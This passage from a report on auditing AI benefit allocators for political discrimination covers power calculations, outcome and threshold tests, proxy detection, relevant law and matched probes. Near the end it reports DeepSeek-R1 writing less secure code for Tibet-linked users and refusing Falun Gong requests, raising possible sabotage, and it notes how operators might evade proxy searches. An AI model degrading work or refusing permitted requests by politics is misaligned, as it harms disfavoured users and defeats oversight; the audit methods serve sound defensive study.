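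Following the same people for longer also helps, but each person's monthly outcomes are likely to be correlated. A family that the allocator refuses in April because its district lacks carers will probably get the same answer in May. Observing 550 dissidents for a year provides 6,600 decisions, which would be enough if the decisions were independent. If a person's monthly outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the auditor needs about 1,150 people for a year.

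### When the allocator targets only a few organisers

A large sample helps little if the allocator punishes very few people. Suppose it picks 50 organisers out of the 50,000 dissidents and refuses everything they ask for in one month. One of them would have received a refusal anyway, so the other 49 or so raise the dissidents' overall refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points. Even with complete records, the standard error is 0.063 points, so an auditor would detect this increase about 36% of the time.

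Now suppose she had made a separate list of 200 known organisers before seeing any outcomes, and that it included those 50. She would expect 4 refusals on this list and find about 53, which chance could not plausibly produce. The gap is so large that a few mistakes in the list would not matter.

But mild penalties are hard to detect with a short list. If the allocator raised the refusal rate for all 200 organisers from 2% to 3%, she would see about 6 refusals instead of 4. She should therefore plan separate tests for organisers, for everyone who has spoken publicly, and for all known dissidents.

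If the auditor does not know who the organisers are, she can look for people with many refusals. If each person has a 2% chance of refusal each month, independent of other months, about 7 in 100,000 would have four or more refusals in a year, so she would expect three or four such people among 50,000 dissidents. If the allocator refused the same 50 organisers every month, she would find more than 50. Staff shortages can also cause repeated refusals, so she should compare the share of dissidents with four or more refusals to the share among matched people who are not dissidents.

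### Testing whether approved dissidents needed more help

The tests so far require the auditor to match people on need. The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test, which compares what happens to people after they are approved. If a lender demands stronger evidence of reliability from minority applicants, the weakest minority applicants it approves should repay more often than the weakest majority applicants it approves. Likewise, if an allocator sets a stricter standard for dissidents, the dissidents it only just approves should have greater need, or benefit more, than the other people it only just approves.

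An outcome test depends on the marginal cases, the people who barely qualify, but auditors usually see only the average outcome for everyone approved. That average includes people far above the threshold, so it can be misleading even if every measurement is correct. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

*A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) gives an example in which officers search any driver, white or Black, who has at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. They find it in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. The rates differ because the two groups have different shares of drivers at each level of risk, but the lower rate could be misread as a sign that officers searched Black drivers on weaker evidence.

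The same thing can happen when the allocator decides who gets a carer. Suppose the legitimate criterion is an applicant's risk of a serious fall without a Saturday carer, and the allocator should approve anyone whose risk is at least 10%. A third of ordinary applicants have a risk of 5%, a third 12% and a third 40%. For dissidents, the three figures are 5%, 12% and 25%.

| Rule for dissidents | Dissidents approved | Average risk of approved dissidents | Others approved | Average risk of approved others |
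|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10%, as for others | Two thirds | 18.5% | Two thirds | 26% |
| At least 20% | One third | 25% | Two thirds | 26% |

Under the equal rule, approved dissidents have less need on average, so the outcome test suggests that the allocator favours them. Under the unequal rule, the averages are almost the same and the test shows no bias, even though the allocator refuses dissidents with a 12% risk and approves others with the same risk.

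Approval rates help separate the two cases. The threshold test, introduced in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), uses both approval rates and later outcomes to estimate the threshold for each group. Its simplified model assumes that a decision-maker sees a signal about each person and acts if the signal is strong enough. As *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) explains, if officers search a group at a lower threshold, that group faces discrimination by definition. The model uses data from many places to estimate the thresholds and the spread of risk in each group together.

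In 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, the threshold test suggested that police discriminated against Black and Hispanic drivers when deciding whom to search. In Raleigh, the ordinary outcome test had suggested discrimination against white drivers, possibly because of infra-marginality. But the threshold test can also indicate discrimination where there is none, for example if officers in the same department follow different search policies. An allocator that changes its standard from week to week as carers become available could cause the same error.

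Both tests have a more basic problem when applied to welfare. A search reveals whether a driver has contraband, but a carer may prevent the fall that would have shown how much the grandmother needed help. Approved people might then have few falls because the allocator chose them well. The auditor therefore needs to estimate what would have happened to them without the carer.

### Inferring the values behind a ranking

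*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) proposes a way to use such estimates to infer what a programme values from how it ranks applicants. The method estimates how much each kind of household benefits, then works out what value the programme would have to place on each household and each kind of benefit to produce that ranking. For example, a programme that ranks households whose health improves above those whose spending rises implicitly puts a high value on health.

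In simplified form, a household's priority is its implicit weight multiplied by its expected benefit. Suppose a carer would save a dissident household 12 hours of unpaid work a week and another household 8, and the allocator gives them equal priority. A comparison of ranks would find no difference, even though the allocator gives each hour saved for the dissident household only two thirds of the weight it gives each hour saved for the other.

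The researchers tested the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican antipoverty programme. They used a causal forest, a machine-learning technique, to estimate how the programme's effects varied between households. The programme ranked indigenous households higher than others. But CDEP's *Auditing What Policies Value* (2023), a summary from a research centre at Columbia University, explains that these households also benefited more, by enough to account for their higher ranking without the programme implicitly giving them greater weight. Overall, the implicit values were close to those Mexican residents expressed in a 2021 survey.

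The auditor's main difficulty is getting reliable estimates of how much dissidents would benefit. A trial that randomly assigned carers would help, but it might include very few dissidents. A low weight may also follow from a published rule. For example, if the rules rank people by need, a severely ill person may come before someone whom a carer would help more. The auditor should therefore first calculate the weights that the published rules imply, then look for a difference between dissidents and others that those rules do not explain.

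### Monitoring every month without more false alarms

Repeating the test every month produces more false alarms. In the running example, an innocent allocator had about a one-in-three chance of triggering at least one within a year.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that remains valid however often the auditor checks the results. She starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bets on each new pair of decisions, one about a dissident and one about a matched comparator. If she stakes a fifth of her fortune each time, it grows by that fraction when the allocator refuses only the dissident, shrinks by that fraction when the allocator refuses only the comparator, and otherwise stays the same.

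If the allocator treats the two groups equally, gains and losses are equally likely, and the bets gain nothing on average. Her fortune then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. She can therefore check it after every decision and raise the alarm if it reaches 20.

If the true refusal rates are 3% for dissidents and 2% for others, she will typically need about 2,900 pairs, or around three months of decisions for a sample of 1,000 dissidents. Because losses compound, she would tend to lose her fortune with a stake of 0.5 even though the allocator is penalising dissidents. Chugg and colleagues therefore use a rule that adjusts the stake after each result.

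The researchers compared their betting test with ordinary tests on credit, census and health-insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false positives. A standard correction allows a 2.5% false-positive rate in the first batch, 1.25% in the second, and so on, which keeps the total below 5% but makes the test very insensitive in later batches. The betting test almost always found unfair models sooner at the same false-positive rate. It also worked when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps.

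The auditor can set a tolerance so that a gap of, say, 0.1 points does not trigger an alarm. She still needs pairs that match on the legitimate criteria, because otherwise she is betting on differences in need. The test may also miss a short penalty. If the allocator treats dissidents worse only in the month before an election, the penalty may end before her fortune reaches 20.

### Testing many services and groups

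An auditor who checks five services for six kinds of worse treatment of four groups of dissidents runs 120 tests. At a 5% false-positive rate, an allocator that treats dissidents the same as everyone else will fail about six of them. If she reports only the failures, the allocator will appear to discriminate against dissidents.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has a false-positive rate of about 0.04%, and the chance of even one false alarm stays below 5%. This makes real gaps harder to detect. Finding a rise in refusals from 2.0% to 2.5% would take about 15,700 dissidents instead of 6,600. She would need fewer for one main test if she chose it in advance, gave it most of the 5%, and split the rest among the others.

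She can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that are false. A limit of 10%, for instance, makes sense if she will investigate every result before accusing anyone. The stricter Bonferroni correction is safer for a public accusation.

The betting test can combine weak signals. The auditor can divide her starting fortune equally among the 120 tests and raise the alarm if the total across the tests reaches 20. Small penalties in care, housing and energy can then trigger the alarm together even if none would have done so alone, but she will know only that the allocator treats some dissidents unequally somewhere.

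To find out where the gap is, the auditor can search half of the records freely and write down the largest gap she finds, such as slower repairs for tenants who signed a petition. She then tests only that claim on the other half, at the full 5% significance level. This leaves half of the sample for the test, which is enough with 50,000 dissidents but not with 200 organisers. For the organisers, she would have to wait for new decisions.

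## Finding political targeting when the allocator has no political inputs

An allocator may be giving people less because of their politics even if it has never received a record of party membership, petitions or protests. So if an outcome audit finds that the allocator refuses dissidents more often than comparable people, the operator can't rule out political targeting by showing from its log that the allocator received no such records.

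### What ordinary records reveal about politics

The household's allocator holds a lot of information that doesn't look political but could indicate the family's politics. The family's address places it in a district with a known voting record. The emergency contact on the grandmother's care file may be another organiser from the mother's housing campaign. The son's computing account records what he reads, and the mother's travel card records her journeys. A language model could even detect a phrase common in opposition newsletters in the request for a Saturday carer.

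Deleting the most revealing of these inputs may not help, because harmless-looking inputs can be revealing in combination. The destination or date of a train journey alone suggests little about the passenger's politics, but a journey to the capital on the day of a rally is a good clue.

Language models can respond to political clues even if nobody names a party. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT a user's opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asked it eight questions about other topics in fresh chats. Its answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often when the opinions leaned Republican, and "democracy" and "global" more often when they leaned Democratic. This happened whether the researchers typed the opinions into a settings box or ChatGPT had stored them from earlier conversations. If an allocator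 has a similar memory, a remark the mother made while asking about heating could affect a later decision about care, so the log should list stored notes among the inputs.

The study was small, measured wording rather than provision, and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Its clues were plain political opinions, so it does not show how well a model can guess someone's politics from travel or shopping. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also cite research in which language models inferred race, age and education from details such as location and hobbies. That research makes political inference from similar details plausible but does not give an accuracy rate for it.

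An allocator could do harm even with poor accuracy. If it used a classifier like the auditor's earlier one, most of the people it flagged would not be dissidents, but delaying everyone it flagged would still delay 80% of dissidents and only 1% of everyone else.

### Proxy capacity and proxy use

In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use, which people often confuse. Proxy capacity is how accurately an input, or a combination of inputs, can stand in for a sensitive trait such as race or politics. Proxy use is how much the input's value contributes to the decision.

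An input can have the capacity to act as a political proxy without being used as one. An allocator might hold a family's postcode only to send the carer to the right address. The postcode would still reveal something about the family's politics, but if changing it never changed a decision, there would be no proxy use.

An allocator that does use the postcode is harder to judge. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that could infer applicants' race from their postcodes but instead groups the postcodes in a way unrelated to race. Likewise, an allocator might refuse Saturday carers in two districts where care agencies have no weekend staff, one an opposition stronghold and the other loyal to the government. The postcode affects the decision, but the allocator takes no political information from it.

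Auditors who look only for capacity will find it almost everywhere. Tschantz warns that they could go "proxy fishing", because among enough inputs and subgroups, some will match the sensitive trait by chance. Capacity also depends on the population. A subscription to a fishing magazine may not predict politics nationally but may predict it well in a port where the crews are on strike. An auditor should therefore measure capacity among the people the allocator serves and confirm it on records she did not use to find it.

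### A four-step test

An auditor with access to the inputs and the model can test for proxy use as follows:

1. She trains a classifier to predict dissent from the allocator's own inputs, using people whose politics she already knows, and checks its accuracy on others.
2. Among people with the same legitimate criteria, she compares the provision of predicted dissidents with that of everyone else.
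3. She removes the suspect inputs, or shuffles them between people, and reruns the allocator's model on the altered records.
4. She repeats the comparison for people whose predicted and actual politics differ.

Suppose 100,000 people with the same household size and assessed need ask for a Saturday carer, and 7,000 of them are dissidents. Travel records turn out to be the best predictor of dissent. Based on their journeys, the classifier marks 20,000 people as likely dissidents, 4,000 of whom are dissidents.

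| Predicted from travel | Actual politics | People | Refused | Rate | Refused after shuffling travel records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissident | Dissident | 4,000 | 160 | 4% | 96 (2.4%) |
| Dissident | Not a dissident | 16,000 | 640 | 4% | 384 (2.4%) |
| Not a dissident | Dissident | 3,000 | 60 | 2% | 72 (2.4%) |
| Not a dissident | Not a dissident | 77,000 | 1,540 | 2% | 1,848 (2.4%) |

The allocator refuses 4% of predicted dissidents and 2% of everyone else. Shuffling the travel records removes the difference, so the allocator relies on those records. The total number of refusals stays at 2,400, but they no longer fall mainly on people who made certain journeys.

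The two middle rows contain the classifier's mistakes, and they show that the allocator is responding to travel patterns. It refuses people who have never opposed anyone at the higher rate if they travel like dissidents, and it refuses dissidents at the lower rate if they travel like everyone else. If it had refused 4% of all dissidents regardless of their journeys, the auditor would look for another source of political information, such as a hidden list or an input she had overlooked.

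An ordinary outcome audit would understate this penalty. It would show refusal rates of about 3.1% for dissidents and 2.3% for others, a gap of 0.8 percentage points, although the allocator doubles the refusal rate for anyone whose journeys it penalizes. Of the 400 extra refusals, 320 fall on non-dissidents, who are in the comparison group. They have as much reason to complain as the dissidents do, and auditors can find them without a list of dissidents.

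The table cannot show why the allocator uses the travel records. Perhaps people who travel a lot at weekends are fitter and need a Saturday carer less. Tschantz treats as a separate question whether a model uses an input *because* the input can stand in for the trait.

### Choosing how to remove an input

The result of the third step can depend on how the auditor removes the input. Tschantz notes that deleting the value, marking it as missing and replacing it with the average could give different results. Some models fail when a value is missing. Shuffling values between people keeps each value realistic but produces impossible people, such as a woman who lives in the far north and takes a southern city's bus every morning. The allocator's decisions about such people may be erratic for reasons unrelated to politics.

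Inputs that carry the same information need to be shuffled together. If the travel card and the phone's location both show that the mother went to the rally, shuffling only one of them may change little, because the allocator still has the other.

Two inputs can also cancel each other out. An allocator might subtract two points for living in an opposition district and add two points for reading a newspaper that everyone there reads. Changing only the district input would alter decisions, even though the two inputs together leave residents no worse off. Tschantz describes definitions of proxy use that give opposite answers in this case. An auditor who cares about provision should report both the effect of the single input and the overall gap.

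She also has to decide whether to retrain the model. Removing travel records from the existing model's inputs shows whether that model relies on them. But a new model trained without them may learn to infer the same information from phone locations or library loans, so deleting the records is a remedy only if the gap does not reopen after retraining.

### Searching the program for a proxy

An auditor who has the full program can look for the step that infers a person's politics. Datta and colleagues break a program into its intermediate calculations and compute two numbers for each. Association measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the calculation's result and the sensitive trait predict each other. Influence is the probability that the final decision changes when one random person's result is replaced with another's. The method reports every calculation that exceeds a chosen threshold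 on both, and a person then judges whether its use is acceptable. An automatic repair can replace part of the program with a constant.

The association has to hold in both directions because a modern model has so many inputs that together they can predict almost any trait. A test that required prediction in only one direction would fail nearly every model.

This search can find a penalty that doesn't show up in approval rates. In one of the paper's examples, a bank uses postcodes to favour white applicants, then evens out the approval rates by offering loans to people who have shown little interest and would probably decline. The program still contains a calculation that identifies race and affects decisions. An allocator could hide a penalty in a similar way by offering Saturday carers to the opposition families that least want them. Counting visits instead of offers might also expose this,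 without any access to the program.

Datta and colleagues tested the method on decision trees, simple models that sort cases using a series of questions. They removed gender from a dataset of about 48,000 people and trained a tree to predict income, as a bank might do before lending. The tree's first question was about relationship status, whose values included "husband" and "wife". For a Japanese credit dataset of 125 people, the first question was about unemployment. Its association with gender was 0.020, compared with 0.005 for the whole model. The researchers thought a lender might be able to justify asking about unemployment.

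The method needs the program's text, data that include the sensitive trait, and an operator who does not try to evade it. The last requirement is a serious limitation here, because the method can give different results for two programs that make identical decisions but are written differently. An operator who expected the search could therefore avoid writing a recognisable political step. The method also doesn't cover large neural networks, which need other techniques.

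### Political information spread over many inputs

A search for a single proxy calculation can miss a large number of different proxies that each have little influence but matter in combination. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their software does not detect these.

For linear models, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, largely solve this problem. A linear model multiplies each input *x*ᵢ by a weight *β*ᵢ and adds up the results. They define a component as any sum that includes a fraction *α*ᵢ of each term:

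*P* = *α*₁*β*₁*x*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*β*ₙ*x*ₙ, with every *α*ᵢ between 0 and 1.

Association is now the squared correlation between *P* and the sensitive trait, and influence is the variance of *P* divided by the variance of the model's output. A fast approximate search finds the most influential components whose association is above a threshold. If the search finds no proxy, none exists above the thresholds, but some of the proxies it flags are false alarms. It took less than a second on the researchers' datasets. It requires the model's weights and the correlations between all the inputs and the trait.

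They tried it on a model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, after removing the inputs that measured race directly. The best single input had an association of 0.73 with the communities' racial make-up. But 58 inputs together formed a proxy with an association of 0.85, and its variance was about a third of the variance of the model's output. Exempting any one input made little difference, because the others could replace it.

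Researchers found only weak proxies for race in the Strategic Subject List, which the Chicago police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting. But they didn't have the real model, so they trained a substitute that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. A proxy they didn't detect could have influenced the remaining 20%. An auditor who studies a substitute for the allocator could miss a proxy for politics in the same way.

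A proxy is even harder to locate when it is spread across many inputs. Suppose 1,000 inputs each have a squared correlation with dissent of only 0.0005 and are uncorrelated with one another. These add up, so the best combination has a squared correlation of 0.5. Removing any one input reduces it to 0.4995, a change no auditor would notice. She can show that the inputs together reveal politics, and she can shuffle them all at once to see if the gap disappears, but she cannot attribute the gap to any one input, and the operator cannot fix the problem by deleting one.

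The threshold also matters more for dissidents than for race. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, but even 0.05 may be too high for a rare group. In the running example, living in the most rebellious district is a strong clue to dissent. But most residents there are not dissidents and most dissidents live elsewhere, so the squared correlation between living there and being a dissident is only about 0.018. A search with a threshold of 0.05 would miss the district.

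### Inputs that predict both dissent and need

People who look after disabled relatives have good reason to protest against cuts in care and to ask for carers. Frequent hospital visits could therefore predict both dissent and need. An allocator that ignored these visits to stay politically neutral would make worse decisions about care.

Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell gene. The test result is associated with race, but a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell disease, and it would be odd to call that discrimination by proxy. He describes a definition by Kraemer and colleagues that avoids this problem by counting an input as a proxy only if the sensitive trait predicts the outcome better than the input does. That definition would be too lenient for detecting discrimination against dissidents. A trait shared by 0.5% of people explains little of the variation in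 almost anything, so nearly every input would predict the outcome better than politics does and would not count as a proxy.

Another approach depends on why the input is predictive. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) attributes this view to the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz. They would object to an insurer that predicts medical costs from membership of a patient support group, because membership predicts costs only through its link to the genetic mutation that causes the disease. They would not call it proxy discrimination if a hiring program favoured an educated vocabulary, even if religious applicants did worse under it, provided that education explained both the vocabulary and the lower rate of religious belief.

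An auditor can apply this idea by checking whether the input predicts need among people who have never dissented. If hospital visits predict falls in that group too, their predictive value does not come from politics. The weekend journeys in the table need the same check, to test the claim that these travellers are fitter. She should also check whether the allocator adjusts for the input by more than the difference in need justifies. If the journeys justify a refusal rate of 2.3% and the actual rate is 4%, the other 1.7 percentage points still need an explanation.

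Yeom and colleagues let the analyst exempt one input whose use is well justified, then search for remaining proxies. In the Chicago data they exempted gang membership, and every remaining component with appreciable influence had an association with race below 0.033. However, exempting an input also exempts any bias in how it was recorded, which would be a problem here if police had recorded gang membership more readily for one race.

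The dispute is often about the allocator's goal. If the operator rewards it for reducing complaints, dissent predicts complaints, so every proxy for dissent is useful and the operator could defend its use as good forecasting. The auditor should therefore accept a justification only if it refers to a published purpose, such as preventing falls.

### Caps on proxy power

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes legal limits on proxies in the United States. Organisations there can often defend a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group by showing that they need the rule. Fagan considers banning near-perfect substitutes for a protected trait, at least where weaker proxies would work. For other proxies, he suggests that if two models achieve the same lawful goal equally well, the law should favour the one with less total proxy power.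 Because small differences are hard to measure, he says courts and regulators might eventually set a cap, such as 5%, below which they would ignore differences between models.

One of Fagan's measures of proxy power is how much more of the variation a model explains when an analyst adds the protected trait. This measure can give the strongest proxies the lowest scores. He describes a bank that predicts defaults perfectly from changes of surname and numbers of joint accounts, which are informative only because they stand in for divorce. Adding marital status would explain nothing more, so the model's measured proxy power would be zero. Fagan warns that the measure is unreliable in some settings, but this failure affects the cases an auditor most wants to catch.

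An auditor could avoid that problem by measuring how much of the variation in refusals politics explains on its own, but a 5% cap would then be far too loose for a rare group. In the running example, the allocator could refuse about 49% of dissidents' requests, compared with 2% of everyone else's, before politics explained 5% of the variation. A cap on the gap in refusal rates would work better for dissidents.

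Fagan's comparison of models is more useful. He would let claimants build a rival model and test it against the defendant's on data that neither side had seen. If a model without travel records predicted falls just as well, the operator would have no good reason to keep using those records. The claimants would need suitable data and a clearly stated goal, and the test data would have to include people's politics, which is itself dangerous.

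### Inextricable links in European law

Weerts and colleagues start from European Union and United Kingdom law, where direct discrimination does not require bad intent and a defendant generally cannot justify it. It can occur when a decision uses a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait, as pregnancy is to sex. They divide the proof into proxy capacity, which here requires an inextricable link between the criterion and the trait, and proxy use, which requires the criterion to have significantly influenced the decision, though not necessarily as the main cause.

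British courts have required an exact correspondence, in which everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected trait, though it need not disadvantage everyone with the trait. In one case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 lost out because of the difference, and the court found direct discrimination against men. The EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat broader and less consistent. Several inputs together can form an exact correspondence. For example, if a school admitted only boys until a certain year, attendance combined with age can identify men.

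Compared with a cap, this test is strict about a few inputs and has little effect on the rest. If politics were a protected trait, an allocator that penalised people for paying opposition party dues would probably fail the test, even if it penalised only some of them. Because 90% of the rebellious district's residents are not dissidents, penalising the district would at most be indirect discrimination, which an operator may try to justify. A proxy made of a thousand weak inputs would be even harder to bring under the test, and Weerts and colleagues say it is unclear how complex a combination courts would accept.

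### Whether these laws protect political opinion

Both proposals borrow from laws written mainly for traits other than political opinion. The American lending and employment statutes that Fagan discusses cover race, sex, religion and, for credit, marital status, but not political opinion. The First Amendment restricts a government that punishes its critics, but a claimant normally has to show that officials acted because of the speech, which is difficult if a model learned the pattern by itself. The amendment also does not generally bind a private operator.

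The EU's main equality directives do not list political opinion either. Weerts and colleagues discuss *WABE*, a case about employers who banned political, philosophical and religious signs at work. The court held that banning all visible signs was not direct discrimination, but that banning only large, conspicuous ones could be, because some religions require head coverings. The protected ground was religion or belief, which the court distinguished from political opinion.

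Other European rules do name political opinion. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on that ground, but binds national governments only when they implement EU law. The European Convention on Human Rights prohibits such discrimination in connection with the rights it protects. Northern Ireland's fair employment law expressly covers political opinion, while the Equality Act in the rest of the United Kingdom protects philosophical beliefs but does not treat support for a party as one.

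A dissident's legal position therefore depends heavily on who runs the allocator and where. In many places, their strongest claim against a private operator may be that it broke its own published rules on who is entitled to what.

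## Submitting matched cases that differ only in politics

In a matched probe, the auditor submits two or more requests that are alike in everything relevant except a political signal, and checks whether the allocator decides them differently. An operator can answer almost any outcome audit by pointing to some difference between dissidents and other people that the auditor did not adjust for. A matched probe leaves less room for that reply because the auditor writes the cases herself.

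### From job applications to care requests

The method comes from correspondence studies, in which researchers answer job advertisements with invented applications that are identical except for one detail. In 2004 the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the applicant's name, and employers called back fewer of the applicants whose names suggested they were Black. Butler and Broockman later wrote to legislators, who answered fewer of the constituents they believed to be Black. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so differences in education or experience could not explain either gap. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes both studies as models for testing AI systems.

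For the Saturday carer, the auditor could invent a family much like the real one and proceed in five steps:

1. She chooses a realistic case near the borderline. A request that the allocator always approves or always refuses cannot reveal anything.
2. She varies one political signal. In one version the mother writes that nobody can reach her on 14 March because she is speaking at a rally against the housing policy.
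3. She adds an opposite version, in which the mother is speaking at a rally for the policy, and a neutral one, in which she is speaking at a flower show. The mother is equally busy in all three.
4. She randomises which version goes to which district and in what order, and leaves time between them so that one invented family does not take the last carer from another.
5. She has someone who cannot see the signal record the outcome, including delays and demands for documents. If the allocator's replies mention the rally, she deletes those words first.

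The version with the opposite politics matters because disclosing any politics can change how a system responds. In *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), language models checked 552 politically neutral claims posted by a "Proud Democrat", a "Proud Republican" or someone with no label. Models from three families judged Democrats' posts false less often than unlabelled ones, possibly because the poster had disclosed something personal and not because of the party. An auditor who compared a critic only with someone who disclosed no politics could not separate the effect of the critic's views from the effect of disclosing any.

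It is also hard to vary politics and nothing else. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) used membership of a college's alumni network to signal race on a résumé, but acknowledged that a college also suggests prestige, region and field of study. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) checked how names come across and found that those signalling race also signalled social class. Similarly, a subscription to an opposition newspaper might suggest that the mother is educated and lives in a city. The auditor should therefore repeat the probe with several unrelated signals, such as a speech, a petition and a party badge. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions, so a result that depends on one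 phrase is weak evidence about politics.

### Counting the pairs with different outcomes

Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 pairs, each with one dissident and one neutral applicant.

| | Other applicant approved | Other applicant refused |
|---|---|---|
| Dissident approved | 742 | 18 |
| Dissident refused | 40 | 200 |

McNemar's test ignores the 942 pairs in which both applicants got the same answer. In the other 58, an allocator that took no account of politics would be as likely to refuse one as the other, so the auditor would expect about 29 of each kind. The test statistic is

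(40 − 18)² / (40 + 18) = 484 / 58 ≈ 8.3.

An allocator that ignores politics would produce a test statistic above 3.84 in about 5% of audits and above 8.3 in about 0.4%. The estimated gap is 2.2 percentage points (22 pairs in 1,000), with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.7.

Pairing makes the estimated gap much more precise. The allocator refused 240 dissidents and 218 others. If an auditor treated the dissidents and the others as unrelated groups, the standard error would be 1.9 percentage points, too large to distinguish the gap from chance. With pairs, the standard error is under 0.8 points, because every applicant with a weak case has a counterpart with an equally weak case. The auditor needs about 940 pairs to detect a gap of this size with 80% power, compared with about 5,700 people in each group without pairing.

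A language model may also give different answers to the same request on different days. This should produce mismatched pairs equally in both directions, so McNemar's test allows for it. With more than two versions, random noise also widens the average gap between the highest and lowest scores. Morla and colleagues submitted each profile under six names and, in an early draft, found that the spread of scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same prompt. They took this for substantial bias, but later proved that if the scores vary only by random noise that follows a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of six will average about 2.25 times the gap between two. For the auditor's three versions, the factor is 1.5.

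### Code for Tibet and Falun Gong

The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike has used matched probes to test whether political signals lower the quality of a model's work. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) covers DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. The model is old by now, but the test is a useful example because it measured something close to provision.

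The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added a short description of who the code was for, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They tried 121 descriptions, including neutral ones, and none was relevant to the programming. They sent each combination of task and description five times, which made 30,250 prompts for each model. Another language model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. A human also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

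DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no description, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline. The absolute difference is 8.2 percentage points. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote a detailed plan for the program and then refused to produce it. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

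The refusals are the stronger finding. Fifty tasks sent five times each give 250 answers, so the 27.2% rate represents only 68 flawed programs, and chance could move it by five or six points in either direction. With 121 descriptions to choose from, some would look bad even for an unbiased model. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked an especially bad result, because the company gave no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other projects in Tibet. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but publishing the rates would be more convincing.

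The comparison also changes both the place and the type of system. CrowdStrike did not publish the November rate for industrial control systems outside Tibet, which would isolate the effect of the place. It also did not report whether it removed the political words before the judge model read the code. If they stayed in, the judge's associations could have affected the scores.

This test is easy to confuse with an earlier CrowdStrike test, which The Washington Post reported in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that in the earlier test 22.8% of programs for industrial control systems had flaws, rising to 42.1% when the user said the system was for the Islamic State. The Decoder calls 22.8% the rate for "standard responses", but the Post's account, in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*,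 describes industrial control as the riskiest kind of request even without a political signal. If that was also true in November, the location in Tibet accounts for only part of the 8.2 points. An auditor can't subtract one test's figure from the other's, though, because the tasks and scoring may have changed in between. DeepSeek also refused 61% of requests for the Islamic State and 45% for Falun Gong, but the Islamic State results are poor evidence of political conditioning because refusing to write software for a terrorist group is legitimate.

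### Explanations for the worse code

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", also taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association may have affected unrelated tasks. Researchers call this kind of spillover emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

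Tom's Hardware lists several possible explanations from the Post's report. DeepSeek might be deliberately sabotaging its opponents, or it might be trying harder for American customers, who received the most secure code in the September test. The training data might also contain fewer good examples of software from Tibet than from the United States. DeepSeek had not replied to the Post's questions.

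Further probes could separate some of these explanations. If a shortage of examples is the cause, code for Greenland or Bhutan should also be worse, even though China has no quarrel with Greenland. If the code is worse only for places and groups that Beijing disfavours, a shortage is much less likely to be the cause. Sabotage is harder to distinguish from an accident of training, because both could produce the same code.

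CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, and its results page ends with an advertisement for its main product. In a podcast, CrowdStrike (2025) said the project began by asking what risks DeepSeek-R1 posed as a coding assistant. An alarming answer helps its business and suits American politicians who want to ban DeepSeek, one of whom cited the research, as Uren reports. These interests don't make the results wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the test and publish all 121 rates.

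They would also need to record which copy of the model they used. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers diverged from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but those from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither copy diverged on sensitive American topics. A clean result from one copy is therefore weak evidence about another with the same name, so an allocator's auditor has to test the copy that serves the public.

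### Dividing money between people with different names

CrowdStrike measured code quality. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 language models to distribute money, which is closer to an allocator's ordinary work. It tested race and gender, not politics, but it shows how much the design of a probe can affect the result.

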